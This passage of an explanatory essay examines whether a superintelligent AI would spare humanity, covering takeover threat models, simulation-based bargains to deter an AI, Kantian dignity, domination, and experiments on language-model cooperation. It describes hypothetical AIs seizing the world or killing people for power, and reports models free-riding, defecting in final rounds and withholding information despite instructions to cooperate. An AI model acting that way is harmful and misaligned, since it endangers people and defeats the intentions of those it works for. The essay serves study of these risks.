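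Butler's conjecture therefore holds in the model only if the AIs still need people and people give more help to the AIs that treat them well. Lo and Zhao add that the second condition may fail because checking how AIs behave takes effort, while everyone shares the benefits of better behaviour. People who leave the checking to others do better than those who do it, so checking can decline until too few people do it to keep the AIs helpful.

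### An AI that might be in a simulation

An AI might restrain itself for reasons that don't depend on people being strong or useful, such as being unable to control its own subordinates. Thompson mentions a 2018 argument by the economist Joshua Gans that a paperclip-making AI might not try to seize every resource, because it would have to give the job to other AIs that could turn against it. That risk could limit its ambitions, but an AI that avoided building powerful helpers might still destroy people with whatever it already had.

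The AI might also be unsure whether it had really taken over the world. An AI that suspected a test, as Hinton warned, might behave well only until the test was over. People with today's technology probably couldn't keep a superintelligence unsure for long. A far more advanced civilisation might be able to, and David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) bases a proposal on this possibility.

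Matolcsi imagines that humans somewhere succeed in building a superintelligence that shares their values, and then settle a large part of the universe. They use some of their resources to simulate many societies that are about to build powerful AI. Whenever an AI takes over one of these simulated societies, they watch what it does. To pass their test, the AI has to leave the people alone, prevent the creation of other dangerous AIs, and rewrite its own code so that it can never harm the people. It must do this before it becomes intelligent enough to work out whether its world is real. An AI that passes receives 10 planets in the real universe, while one that fails can expect at most a computer to run on.

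An AI that had just taken over the real Earth would have to consider whether it was in one of these simulations. Let *q* be the probability it assigns to being in one, and suppose it cares only about how many planets it can cover with paperclips. Sparing people gains it 10 planets if the world is a simulation and loses it one if the world is real. It should therefore spare them if 10*q* is greater than 1 − *q*, which only requires *q* to be above one in eleven. If it later became certain that the world was real, it would already have committed itself to sparing people, and it could settle the rest of the universe without harming anyone on Earth.

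Matolcsi thinks people could get even more from an AI that mainly wanted to survive. Such an AI might hand over power to a successor that shared human values and promised to protect it. The simulators would guarantee the AI's survival if it handed over power, give it a 50% chance if it only spared people, and give it at most a 25% chance if it harmed them.

Sparing the Earth might mean giving up more than one planet, because the quickest way to start settling the universe could be to turn the whole Earth into a factory. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose at most one part in 100 million, even allowing for rival aliens who are also expanding. He thinks enough people would give up that much to save their families.

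### Soares's reply

Soares rejected the idea of fooling the AI with simulations, because an AI that cares about the universe, and not just about its own experiences, has no reason to be impressed by how many there are. It will compare what people offer in the worlds where they succeed with what it would give up in the worlds where they fail. If people succeed in one world in ten, they have to offer more than 9 planets for each one they want back, and if they succeed in one in a hundred, more than 99.

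Matolcsi mostly agreed with this description. He sees the proposal as *acausal trade*, in which two parties who can never communicate each do something for the other because each can predict what the other will do. He kept the simulations in the proposal because the first AI to take over might not reason like an ideal trader, and might respond more readily to the possibility that it is being watched.

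Soares's main objection was that the successful worlds might be far too rare to offer enough in return. Someone who thinks humanity has a 20% chance of building a safe superintelligence doesn't have to believe that it succeeds in 20% of worlds. Similarly, you can be unsure whether a very long number is prime without believing that it is prime in some worlds and not in others. The difficulty of the problem and people's ability to solve it might already settle the outcome in almost every world.

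He put this in terms of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every quantum coin toss splits the world into branches. If humanity were 75 lucky tosses away from success, only one branch in 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²², would survive. The survivors in that branch could hand over everything they had and still struggle to buy one star for the people in all the others. Branches that split off earlier in history had more time to turn out differently, so more of them survive. But their people are more distantly related to us and may care less about us, and they would have many other doomed civilisations to rescue.

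Matolcsi replied that the rescuers could come from a branch that split from ours even 200 years ago, provided their civilisation was enough like ours to have the same idea. He also doubted that the future was so fixed. A war over Taiwan, for instance, could halt the production of advanced chips and give people more time. He added that if success really depended on 75 lucky tosses, nobody's work on AI safety could make much difference, yet Soares had devoted his career to that work. Soares answered that he didn't know which outcome was nearly settled, and that this uncertainty was reason enough to keep working.

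Matolcsi has a good point about history, because small events can change who is born and who ends up in charge. But neither he nor Soares can measure how often civilisations like ours succeed. If one in a million succeeds, the trade would take a few million planets for each one saved, which still looks feasible, but it would look hopeless if only one in 10²² does.

The rescuers would also have to keep their side of the bargain. People today can promise to give up the planets, but they can't bind their descendants, who will already be safe and may prefer to keep the planets for themselves. One commenter compared such a pledge to a child's promise to spend all his future wealth on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi replied that an adult might well honour a promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his wealth on action figures. That is plausible for some people, and the scheme needs only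 a few such people if they are rich enough.

Another commenter observed that an AI that had already wiped out humanity could also run simulations, rewarding young AIs for being ruthless. Matolcsi expects people to offer more than such an AI would, because many of them would give several planets to save the Earth, while an AI that only counts planets wouldn't give up more than one to gain one. Even so, a young AI might think of so many possible simulators, with so many different wishes, that it ignores them all. Matolcsi lists this among the ways the plan could fail, along with an AI not taking the simulation idea seriously.

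### Selling people to aliens

Soares had argued that simulators would waste most of their effort on imaginary AIs, because they couldn't tell which ones had really existed. Matolcsi offered him a bet, to be settled by a panel of judges, and while they were working out the terms, Soares accepted that this argument was wrong. An advanced civilisation could look for a real species that was about to build a dangerous AI and make its offer there.

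But he thought this made the simulation unnecessary. The aliens could introduce themselves and buy the AI's creators from it, instead of hiding and testing it. An AI that expects to meet such buyers has a reason to keep people, or at least a record of them, even if it doesn't care about them. Soares conceded that some aliens might buy people to honour a bargain of this kind. He still expected many to have purposes of their own, so people's lives afterwards would more likely be strange than good.

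A buyer who wanted humans might not need the AI to keep them alive in the meantime. One participant in the discussion suggested that an AI might quickly scan people's brains, use the Earth as it liked, and revive humanity a few years later. That would avoid most of the loss from delay. Matolcsi says he would give the AI 10 planets for leaving people alone on Earth but only 2 for scanned people living in a virtual world, so that it would have a reason to leave them alone.

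He doesn't think any of this would prevent a violent takeover. He would reduce the AI's reward in proportion to the number of people killed. But a few planets matter very little to an AI that could gain most of the universe if its world is real and it acts before its rivals do. He writes that it probably wouldn't drop nuclear weapons on Papua New Guinea for no reason, but the promise of a few planets wouldn't stop it from dropping them on the United States if that brought it closer to ruling the world.

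## Whether cooperation from self-interest would respect human dignity

An AI might tax people, trade with them, or spare them in the hope of being given ten planets. In each case, people would survive because the AI expects something in return. Many people want more than survival, including freedom and some respect, and an AI acting out of self-interest might provide neither.

### Price and dignity

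In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant imagined a realm of ends, a community whose members all make its laws and live under them. He wrote that everything in it "has either a price or a dignity". A thing has a price if something equivalent can replace it, and a dignity if nothing can.

Kant distinguished dignity from two kinds of price. Skill and hard work have a market price, because they meet needs people generally have. Wit and a lively imagination have an "affective price", because they please somebody's taste. Human beings themselves have dignity, which Kant based on autonomy, their capacity to live by moral laws they give themselves.

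Kant's rule for treating people is to use humanity "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". The word "merely" matters, because anyone who hires a plumber uses the plumber as a means. In his example, a man breaks the rule by borrowing money on a promise he doesn't intend to keep. The lender could never agree to what the borrower is really doing. A fair trade with an AI might therefore satisfy the rule, even if the AI traded only for gain.

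An indifferent AI with no other reason for restraint would keep a worker only until a cheap enough machine could do the work. To such an AI, the worker has a price in Kant's sense, since it accepts the machine as an equivalent. Once the trade no longer benefited the AI, it would take the worker's field, although nothing about the worker had changed. If the AI respected the worker's dignity, the worker's survival would not depend on whether such a machine existed.

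Even an AI that cares about people may harm them for a large enough gain. The caring AI in the earlier example chose the empty site, worth 99, because it subtracted 2.5 from the inhabited site's value of 100 for the harm of building there. If the inhabited site had yielded 103, the AI would have built on it, because 103 minus 2.5 is still more than 99. Giving human welfare more weight would only have raised the yield needed to outweigh the harm.

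Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, argues that dignity in Kant's sense is a status that people have and not a kind of value. On this reading, respect for dignity rules out some options before the AI compares the rest, so no yield would justify destroying the people on the inhabited site. Developers who wanted an AI to respect dignity would have to give it a rule of this sort as well as concern for people's welfare. (They would also have to decide what it should do when every option breaks the rule.)

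Kant also discussed indifference, describing a prosperous man who sees others struggling and thinks, "What has it to do with me?" The man takes nothing from them and does nothing to help. Kant accepted that humanity could survive if everyone behaved like this, but he thought the man couldn't consistently want it, because he might need help himself. This argument wouldn't apply to a superintelligence that expected never to need anyone. Kant's other argument, which doesn't depend on need, is that treating people as ends means helping them achieve their own aims as far as one can. An AI that simply left people alone would still fail to treat them as ends.

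### Four ways to survive

Keeping people alive, making them comfortable, leaving them free and respecting their dignity are different things. On one common view, people are free if nobody interferes with what they choose to do. The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a more demanding view, which he calls republican: people are free only if nobody *could* interfere with them at will.

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three ways people could lose power to AIs. *Domination* means AIs have illegitimate power over people. *Incapacitation* means people can no longer build good lives for themselves, and *disenfranchisement* means humanity loses its influence over where civilisation is going. The table applies these distinctions to four futures in which an AI far stronger than humanity lets people live.

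| What the AI does | Survival | Welfare | Freedom | Dignity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes people | While they produce enough | Could be good | Lost, on Pettit's view | Violated |
| Keeps them in a small, comfortable habitat | Yes | Good | Depends on who runs the habitat | Depends on how they got there |
| Alters them to suit its taste | Doubtful | Good by their new standards | Only to follow wishes the AI gave them | Violated |
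| Serves them well, but they can't overrule it | Yes | Good | Lost, on Pettit's view | Depends on how it uses its power |

The taxed population might be richer than people are today. Suppose they produced 60 before the AI took over and now produce 100, of which the AI takes 30. They are better off by 10. Whether the AI dominates them then depends on what makes power illegitimate. Bales describes two views that the philosopher Amy Allen points to. On one, power over people is domination unless the ruler exercises it *for* their benefit, which this AI does not. On the other, power is not domination if the people do in fact benefit. Bales prefers to call the arrangement domination and weigh the benefit against it. The objection is to being taxed by a ruler people can't remove, since democracies also tax their citizens but can be voted out. On Kant's account, the AI also violates people's dignity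 by taking their property without their agreement, because he thought attacks on people's freedom and property were especially clear cases of using them merely as means.

If an AI gave people in a habitat a trillionth of the Sun's output, they could have good food, good company and interesting work. If they ran the habitat themselves, they would avoid incapacitation, but they would still have no say in what happened outside. Bales considers a more generous version, in which humanity keeps the Earth and AIs build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. He says some people would deny that this counts as disempowerment, and he doesn't settle the question. For Kant, it would also matter how people came to be in the habitat. If the AI moved them there by force because it wanted the Earth, it treated them as an obstacle, even if their new home was pleasant.

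Kant thought people had a duty to develop their talents, even if they could live comfortably without doing so. He described a well-off man who prefers to enjoy himself, and wrote that humanity could survive if everyone lived that way, but that no rational being could want it. Kant considered this a duty to oneself, however, so people who wasted their lives in a habitat might have only themselves to blame, as long as the AI had left them something worthwhile to do.

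In the third case, the AI likes having people around but would prefer them to be different. It might make them more cheerful or remove their wish to leave. Such an AI values people for the pleasure they give it, which is what Kant calls an affective price. If it keeps people because they amuse it, it has a reason to replace them with something more amusing, much as Habryka's dog lover may buy a puppy instead of taking in a stray.

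If welfare means getting what you want, the altered people may have lost nothing, because the AI has made them want what they get. They are also free on the first view of freedom, since nobody stops them from doing what they want. But by the standards they held before, they may have lost almost everything, and it isn't clear that the same people are still alive. This is a good reason not to rely on either welfare or freedom, in these senses, alone. Bales notes that influencing someone's preferences is a way of exercising power. For Kant, the AI would be treating people as material, because it would be choosing their aims for them.

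### A kind master

The fourth case is the hardest to judge, because people have everything they want except the power to overrule the AI. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit traces his view of freedom to ancient Rome, where the usual picture of unfreedom was a slave with a kind master who might never give an unwelcome order but could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003) asks readers to imagine how it feels when their welfare depends on someone else's decision and they have no recourse.

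Pettit defines one party as dominating another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the party with the power to take account of what the people affected think is in their interests. Government can therefore be compatible with freedom if citizens can effectively challenge its decisions.

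Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, responds to a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow writes that "the pets of kind owners are still pets". He also considers an AI that asks people what they want and then does it. A government that listens to its citizens does much the same, but its citizens can overthrow it if it stops listening, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence.

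Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test", which says that free people can look each other in the eye without bowing and scraping. He argues that people living under a superintelligence would fail this test because they would have a strong reason to please it, as dogs please their owners. He concludes that if there is a real risk of building a superintelligence, concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt the research, even if developers knew how to make the AI friendly.

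Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, tests an imaginary AI ruler with limited powers against six standards that people apply to human institutions, including legitimacy and accountability. Rost finds serious failures on four. Better institutions might fix two of these failures by keeping the AI to its assigned role and making the system more robust. Domination is harder to fix because people can contest a decision only if they can tell when the AI is treating them arbitrarily, and they may be unable to do so if its reasoning is permanently beyond them.

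By Pettit's standard, an AI that could defeat humanity would dominate it whatever the AI wanted. He allows for degrees of domination, but a superintelligence would rank near the top of the scale even if it never used its power. *Digital Domination* (2025), which defends the republican view for AI, also points to critics who think freedom requires only non-interference, so a kind master who never interferes leaves people free. That is less reassuring if people cannot be sure the master will stay kind.

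In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) answers Sparrow by comparing a friendly superintelligence to God. An all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God could also interfere with people whenever he chose, and nobody could overthrow him. So if Sparrow is right, people should hope that God doesn't exist. Luck thinks anyone who rejects this conclusion must reject part of the argument, and suggests giving up the assumption that people should want as much freedom as possible.

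To support this, Luck describes two futures. In both, humanity uses a friendly superintelligence to transform itself, becomes decadent, and decides to wipe out alien civilisations that might threaten its luxuries. In the first, the AI cannot act against humanity's interests, so the aliens die. In the second, the AI can act against those interests and stops the attack. Luck finds the second future better, even though its AI dominates people. Luck concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as they can have while something can still stop them for the right reasons. Parents have this kind of power over their children, and the philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that removing it would do children more harm than good.

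University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* similarly argues that machines morally better than people might stop us from favouring our own tribe, and that losing the freedom to behave badly isn't always a loss. But *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"* (Koutsakis and Giannakaki, 2024) calls Luck's approach highly problematic if we understand how a superintelligence works, and even more so if we don't.

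Luck's example is convincing about the aliens, whose lives matter more than humanity's freedom to kill them. But it shows only that *something* should be able to stop humanity, not that one unchallengeable AI should. Luck doesn't claim that building a friendly superintelligence would be good, and isn't confident that it would interfere only for the right reasons. Luck's defence also doesn't support rule by an indifferent AI, which would interfere whenever doing so served its interests. If domination is ever acceptable, it is because the ruler has good motives, which an AI that cooperates purely out of self-interest lacks.

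### How people might lose power

Bales asks how people could end up in such a position. He assumes that AIs become very powerful and don't care whether people flourish, and examines whether people must then lose power. He thinks the obvious argument that this loss is inevitable confuses *power-over*, the ability to make others do things, with *power-to*, the ability to get things done. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and can do more with it, and the patients who recover can do more too. AIs could likewise become more capable without making people less capable.

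AIs might still seek power over people, to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales argues that the AIs' abilities may have to fall in a "Goldilocks zone" for this to happen. An AI below the zone can't control people, and one above it has little to gain from their work and little to fear from them. He isn't sure that the zone exists. Even an AI inside it might prefer trade to force, because people could fight back with AIs of their own.

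An AI could also incapacitate people by taking the resources they live on, and this doesn't depend on the zone. Bales thinks the most important question here is how far the AI's goals extend. An AI whose goal is to give advice on a single share purchase within the next minute needs very little, while one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, forever, might take everything. He concludes that the case that AIs will disempower humans is relatively strong if Bostrom and Yudkowsky are right about how capable and ambitious AIs will be, but he considers the arguments for those assumptions speculative.

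Bales sets aside the possibility that people give up power without any AI seizing it. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, described how this could happen in a 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and run the factories better than people can, even people with AI assistance. Human managers only slow the company down, so they and the owners have a strong incentive to step back. If the same thing happens throughout the economy, markets may come to serve machines at least as much as people.

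In this story, each decision to delegate could be sensible by itself, and the outcome doesn't require anyone to wish people harm or any AI to rebel. Ball compares the people who remain to passengers in a very nice car who can't control where it is going, and he describes their work as mostly play-acting. He thinks this could happen even if developers succeeded in giving AIs good values. He despises the belief that something like it is inevitable, or nearly so, which he calls the "silent consensus".

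*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes similar pressure among states. Governments want AIs that increase their influence, and AIs that don't prioritize gaining power are likely to lose out to those that do.

It is hard to say who violates anyone's dignity in Ball's story. Kant's rule is about how an agent treats a person, but here thousands of owners each make a reasonable choice, and the harm comes from all the choices together. Most people don't own companies, so they never agree to these choices. The loss is easier to identify on Pettit's account, because people come to depend on systems they can't challenge, whether or not anyone intended this.

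Ball considers the objection that humans don't control the world now. He agrees that nobody is in overall charge, but replies that humans collectively are still the Earth's main actors, with no other species seriously competing for resources. He bases their claim to stay in that position on their history of building civilisation and discovering morality and law. He also argues that a citizen doesn't lose standing because a neighbour has better judgement, and so shouldn't lose it when a more intelligent machine arrives.

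The argument about the neighbour is a good one, and close to Kant's view that skill has only a price. However, it supports equal standing better than it supports human primacy. Citizens can have full rights without being in charge, and their rights don't entitle them to keep a cleverer neighbour out of office. In a discussion at Forethought, one participant favoured handing control to AIs, but only after people had made AIs that were smart, reflective and virtuous. Another worried that a conspiracy could manipulate even a parliament of several AI models.

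### Whether an AI would deserve the same respect

Kant attributed dignity to "every rational being", so some AIs might have it too. If they did, people who demanded that an AI devote itself to human welfare might be treating it merely as a means.

Conitzer's fictional memoirs of humans who serve ants offer a way to test this. In the sixth, laboratories full of human scientists cover Mars, and humans are expanding through the galaxy to keep the ants safe, while the ants stay on Earth and don't know what a planet is. The humans may not alter the anthill because it is sacred. The seventh is by a lowly engineer who builds spaceships for ants. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided that some ants would want to travel at nearly the speed of light if they could understand what that meant.

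Most readers will probably feel that the humans in the story are wasting their lives. Conitzer expects readers to regret the humans' subservience, but he does not argue for or against giving AI its freedom. He also warns that the analogy may mislead, because the humans stand for AIs and readers naturally sympathise with humans.

The case for the AI starts from the similarity between these humans and the people an AI altered to suit its taste. In both cases, someone else has chosen what a mind will want. The AI researcher Richard Sutton goes further and asks whether it would be so bad if AIs replaced humanity, and Google's co-founder Larry Page once called Elon Musk a "specieist" for taking humanity's side. Bales allows that if AIs had moral status and outnumbered humans in a mixed society, it might be fair for them to have most of the influence. But he adds that this wouldn't make it desirable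 to create such a society.

One answer is that respect demands much less than service. The humans in the sixth memoir give up a galaxy for the ants, whereas Kant's rule would let an AI pursue its own projects as long as it didn't treat people merely as means. People would owe the AI the same respect, so asking for it doesn't deny the AI equal standing, though training the AI to want only human welfare might.

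Another answer is that an AI needs the capacity for morality, not just intelligence, to have dignity. Kant based dignity on this capacity, and an AI that could plan brilliantly but never act on a moral reason would lack it. His view would exclude a paperclip maximiser, though perhaps not an AI that could reflect on its goals and change them for moral reasons.

Limits on what an AI can want might not wrong it, even if it has dignity. Sparrow suspects that a machine whose makers had fixed its desires wouldn't be a real agent. Luck replies that most people can't genuinely want to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. An AI made unable to want to harm people could likewise be an agent, and it isn't obvious that its makers would have wronged it. Changing the desires of an AI that already had its own would be harder to justify, for the same reason that it would be wrong for an AI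 to alter people.

In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the charge that they favour humans. They say they care about minds of every kind, including minds that run on transistors, and would feel betrayed if humanity created thinking, feeling machines only to enslave them. But they expect that most possible AIs wouldn't care about other minds in return. Such an AI could use up the resources that every other civilisation, including alien ones, needed. Soares imagines one that burns all life on Earth for fuel and fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows that nobody is there to watch. Giving such an AI absolute power out of respect for different values would leave no beings with other values to respect. They would like humanity to build superintelligence someday, after learning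 much more about how to create minds that could live alongside others.

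## What the behaviour of present AI systems shows

No AI system today could defeat humanity, so nobody can test the parking lot analogy directly. But researchers can observe how present systems act when cooperating means giving something up, and examine cases where they have done harm. Most of the evidence concerns *language models*, which developers train on huge amounts of human writing and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

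If more capable models cooperated more, that would support the hope that smarter minds are kinder. If harmful models acted out of malice, the danger would differ from the one in the analogy with ants, which people harm through indifference.

### Reasoning and free-riding

Economists often study cooperation with a *public goods game*. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, put each model in a group of four. Every player starts with 100 points and either keeps them or puts them in a shared pot, which the experimenters double and split equally. Players get back only 50 points from their own contribution, whatever the others do. But if all four contribute, each ends up with 200 points, instead of the 100 they would have if nobody did.

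Li and Shirado compared ordinary models with *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer. Each model played a single round 100 times:

| Developer | Ordinary model | Contributed | Reasoning model | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 23% | R1 | 0% |
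| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 93% |

In every family, reasoning models contributed less than non-reasoning models, though the difference was small for Claude. GPT-4o's contribution rate also fell from 96% to 33% when it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning before choosing.

Over ten rounds, groups of o1 earned less than a fifth of what groups of GPT-4o earned. In mixed groups, o1 did better than its partners by free-riding on them, but the partners gradually contributed less. In groups with two of each model, the contribution rate fell from 57.5% to below 50%.

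Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar pattern in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round and a pot that grew by 60% before the players shared it. If all seven shared one pot, each token returned 0.23 tokens to the player who contributed it. Players could join a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish each other. The ordinary model Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier experiment, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4.

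However, more reasoning didn't always mean less cooperation, even in 2025. The reasoning model o3-mini contributed an average of 9.3 tokens at its lowest reasoning setting, 11.1 at the middle one and 12.6 at the highest, though the highest setting had only one run.

Neither experiment gave the models a goal. A reasoning model may have treated the game as an economics exam question, where the textbook answer is to keep the money. If so, its choice would be weak evidence of what it would do with goals of its own.

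### Newer models

Results from 2026 show no consistent link between capability and cooperation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play the prisoner's dilemma for a single round.

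Which company developed a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability. Cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70% of the time and its small Haiku models about 40%.

Some of these comparisons are unreliable. The nine strongest models played only against programs with fixed strategies, once per pairing, while the cheaper models also played each other. A model that reciprocates cooperation will score lower with selfish partners, so the gap between Anthropic's large and small models may partly reflect which partners they had. Differences in partners can't explain GPT-5 Nano's score, because it cooperated only 2% of the time even after its partner had cooperated.

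Successive models from OpenAI and Google moved in opposite directions on cooperation, so capability alone does not determine how cooperative a model is. How developers train a model seems to matter more, which fits the earlier point that the orthogonality thesis does not settle which goals an AI will actually have.

Reasoning also seems to make some newer models follow incentives more closely. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, and found that they took more account of their partner's strategy than models without reasoning did. Unlike those models, they also cooperated every time in the *harmony game*, where cooperating is each player's best choice whatever the other does.

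*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models were told how similar their partner was to them. Cooperating makes more sense with a similar partner, who will probably make the same choice. The experimenters calculated that a player should switch from defecting to cooperating at 50% similarity. Gemini switched sharply at that point when it reasoned at length, and more gradually when it reasoned less. An indifferent AI would behave this way, cooperating only when that serves its goal.

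### Cooperation out of habit

Other recent models keep cooperating when it serves no purpose. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each and let them contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120, a catastrophe destroyed everyone's remaining units with probability *p*. If the players reach the target by contributing equally, each keeps 20 units. If nobody contributes, each can expect to keep 40 × (1 − *p*), so the group does better by reaching the target only if *p* is above one half.

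Huynh and colleagues tested one model from each of five developers: Grok 4.20, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Four of the five paid roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Four also paid when there was no risk, although the money then helped nobody. Several models could work out which strategy would earn more at a given risk, but kept paying about the same amount.

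A high cooperation rate is weak evidence that a model cares about its partners, because kindness can't explain why a model would pay into a pool that benefits no one. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that several models kept cooperating when the context changed in ways that affected people's behaviour.

Prompt wording can change these habits. When Huynh and colleagues told the models that only their own final cash mattered, most of them paid much less at zero risk. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, the model Gemma almost stopped cooperating when the prompt described its partner as, for example, 20% different instead of 80% similar. If small changes in wording can have such large effects, the games measure a model's response to instructions at least as much as its goals. A superintelligence with settled final goals might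 not respond to such instructions at all.

### Helping when it costs nothing

In most of these games, cooperating means giving something up. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removed that sacrifice. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that required information held by the other copies. An agent lost nothing by sending information and kept what it sent. The instructions told every agent to cooperate and to maximise the group's total revenue.

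This comes closer to testing whether an agent cares slightly about others. Apart from its instructions, an indifferent agent has no reason to send or withhold information here, while an agent that cares at all about the others' success has a reason to send it. OpenAI's o3 achieved only 17% of the best possible result, whereas the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 79%. Capability had almost no correlation with performance across eight models, though that is a small sample.

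To find out whether the models were unhelpful or just bad at the task, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini all scored above 90%, so they could do the work. When software made the requests and the models answered, all three scored below 20%. Many of the notes agents wrote before acting gave strategic reasons for withholding information, though a small bonus for sharing it helped.

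The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling to cooperate is weaker, because it answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game and may have struggled with the number of automated requests. But GPT-5-mini answered only 45% in the ordinary game, even though it was told to cooperate and had nothing to gain by refusing.

Thinking ahead can help AI agents preserve a shared resource. In GovSim, a simulation from 2024, groups of language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports that most groups failed to preserve the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of these failures to the models' inability to reason about long-term consequences, and cites later work in which agents that explicitly considered the future did better. Restraint in a fishery can be self-interested, like that of Thompson's patient ruler, who leaves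 people enough to keep producing.

All the agents in GovSim had equal rights to the resource. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, no earlier experiment with language models had given one agent the formal right to seize everything left in a shared pool. Even that right would give an agent much less power than the analogy assumes, because the agent would still be bound by the experimenters' rules.

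### The last round

When players know which round is the last, they know that nobody can punish them for defecting in it. On a very small scale, this resembles the position of an AI that people can no longer retaliate against.

In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time up to the ninth, then never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 started close to 100% and still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth round. People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round.

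Someone who saw only the first nine rounds could easily have mistaken Gemini's cooperation for goodwill. Anyone who makes an agreement with an AI that is growing stronger faces the same problem.

Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that they may simply not have considered that defection in the last round can't be punished. Habit is a serious possibility, because most of the models that Huynh and colleagues tested, which included Claude Haiku 4.5, kept contributing when it could do no good. The stakes were also only points in a game, and a model that gives up two points in the tenth round might not cooperate when it could gain far more by defecting.

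### Training in a world that does not respond

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that greater capability won't produce cooperation by itself, given how developers train AI. A model learns from a fixed collection of text. Developers then adjust it to meet a fixed standard for good answers and measure its progress with fixed tests. Nothing in this process changes strategy in response to the model, so the model gets no practice with partners who adapt to it.

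They call this approach *solipsistic*, after the philosophical idea that only one's own mind exists. The approach assumes that the AI's actions don't affect the world, that the world will stay the same after training, and that other agents are just things to predict. The extreme result would be a solipsistic superintelligence, which could solve any problem that didn't change in response to its solutions.

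Trivedi and colleagues define *cooperation* as something a whole society does. A large group usually has several stable arrangements open to it, some much better than others, and cooperation is how it settles on a good one. An AI could contribute generously in every public goods game and still push society into a bad arrangement.

In one example, Trivedi and colleagues consider AI systems that book restaurant tables. To use made-up numbers, suppose past records show that making three bookings and cancelling two raises a customer's chance of getting a good table from 60% to 90%. Once every booking system does this, restaurants overbook to protect themselves, and the chance falls to 50%. Trivedi and colleagues call the difference between the expected 90% and the actual 50% a *train-test-deploy gap*, and its cause *endogenous non-stationarity*, meaning that the AI's own behaviour changed the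 environment.

The standard mathematical model of a single decision-maker leaves this out. It gives a fixed probability

*P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)

that action *a* in situation *s* will lead to situation *s*′. Once other agents respond to the AI, the probability also depends on π, the AI's whole way of acting:

*P*<sub>π</sub>(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)

The more aggressively an AI exploits a pattern in past data, the more reason others have to change their behaviour and destroy the pattern. Trivedi and colleagues therefore call this kind of optimisation *self-undermining*.

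Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a very clever AI could not be relied on to predict how the restaurants would react, because past data can't show how people will respond to a system that has never existed, people also react to predictions about them, and there are too many possible combinations of reactions to model. They add that even perfect predictions would not give people a say in what happened to them, and that an arrangement lasts only while the people in it accept it as legitimate.

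These answers are less convincing for an AI far stronger than humanity. It wouldn't have to predict every reaction if it could try something on a small scale and adjust. It could also ignore people who rejected its rule, because they couldn't do much about it. Its train-test-deploy gap would be much smaller, but it would also have less reason to cooperate. The argument therefore applies best to a period in which many AIs and people still depend on each other.

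Trivedi and colleagues also argue that competition may not weed out uncooperative AIs, because selection favours cooperation only under certain conditions, for example when partners meet repeatedly, can recognise each other and can punish bad behaviour. But AI systems often deal with strangers or through intermediaries. Competing pricing systems have already learned to keep prices high without instructions to collude.

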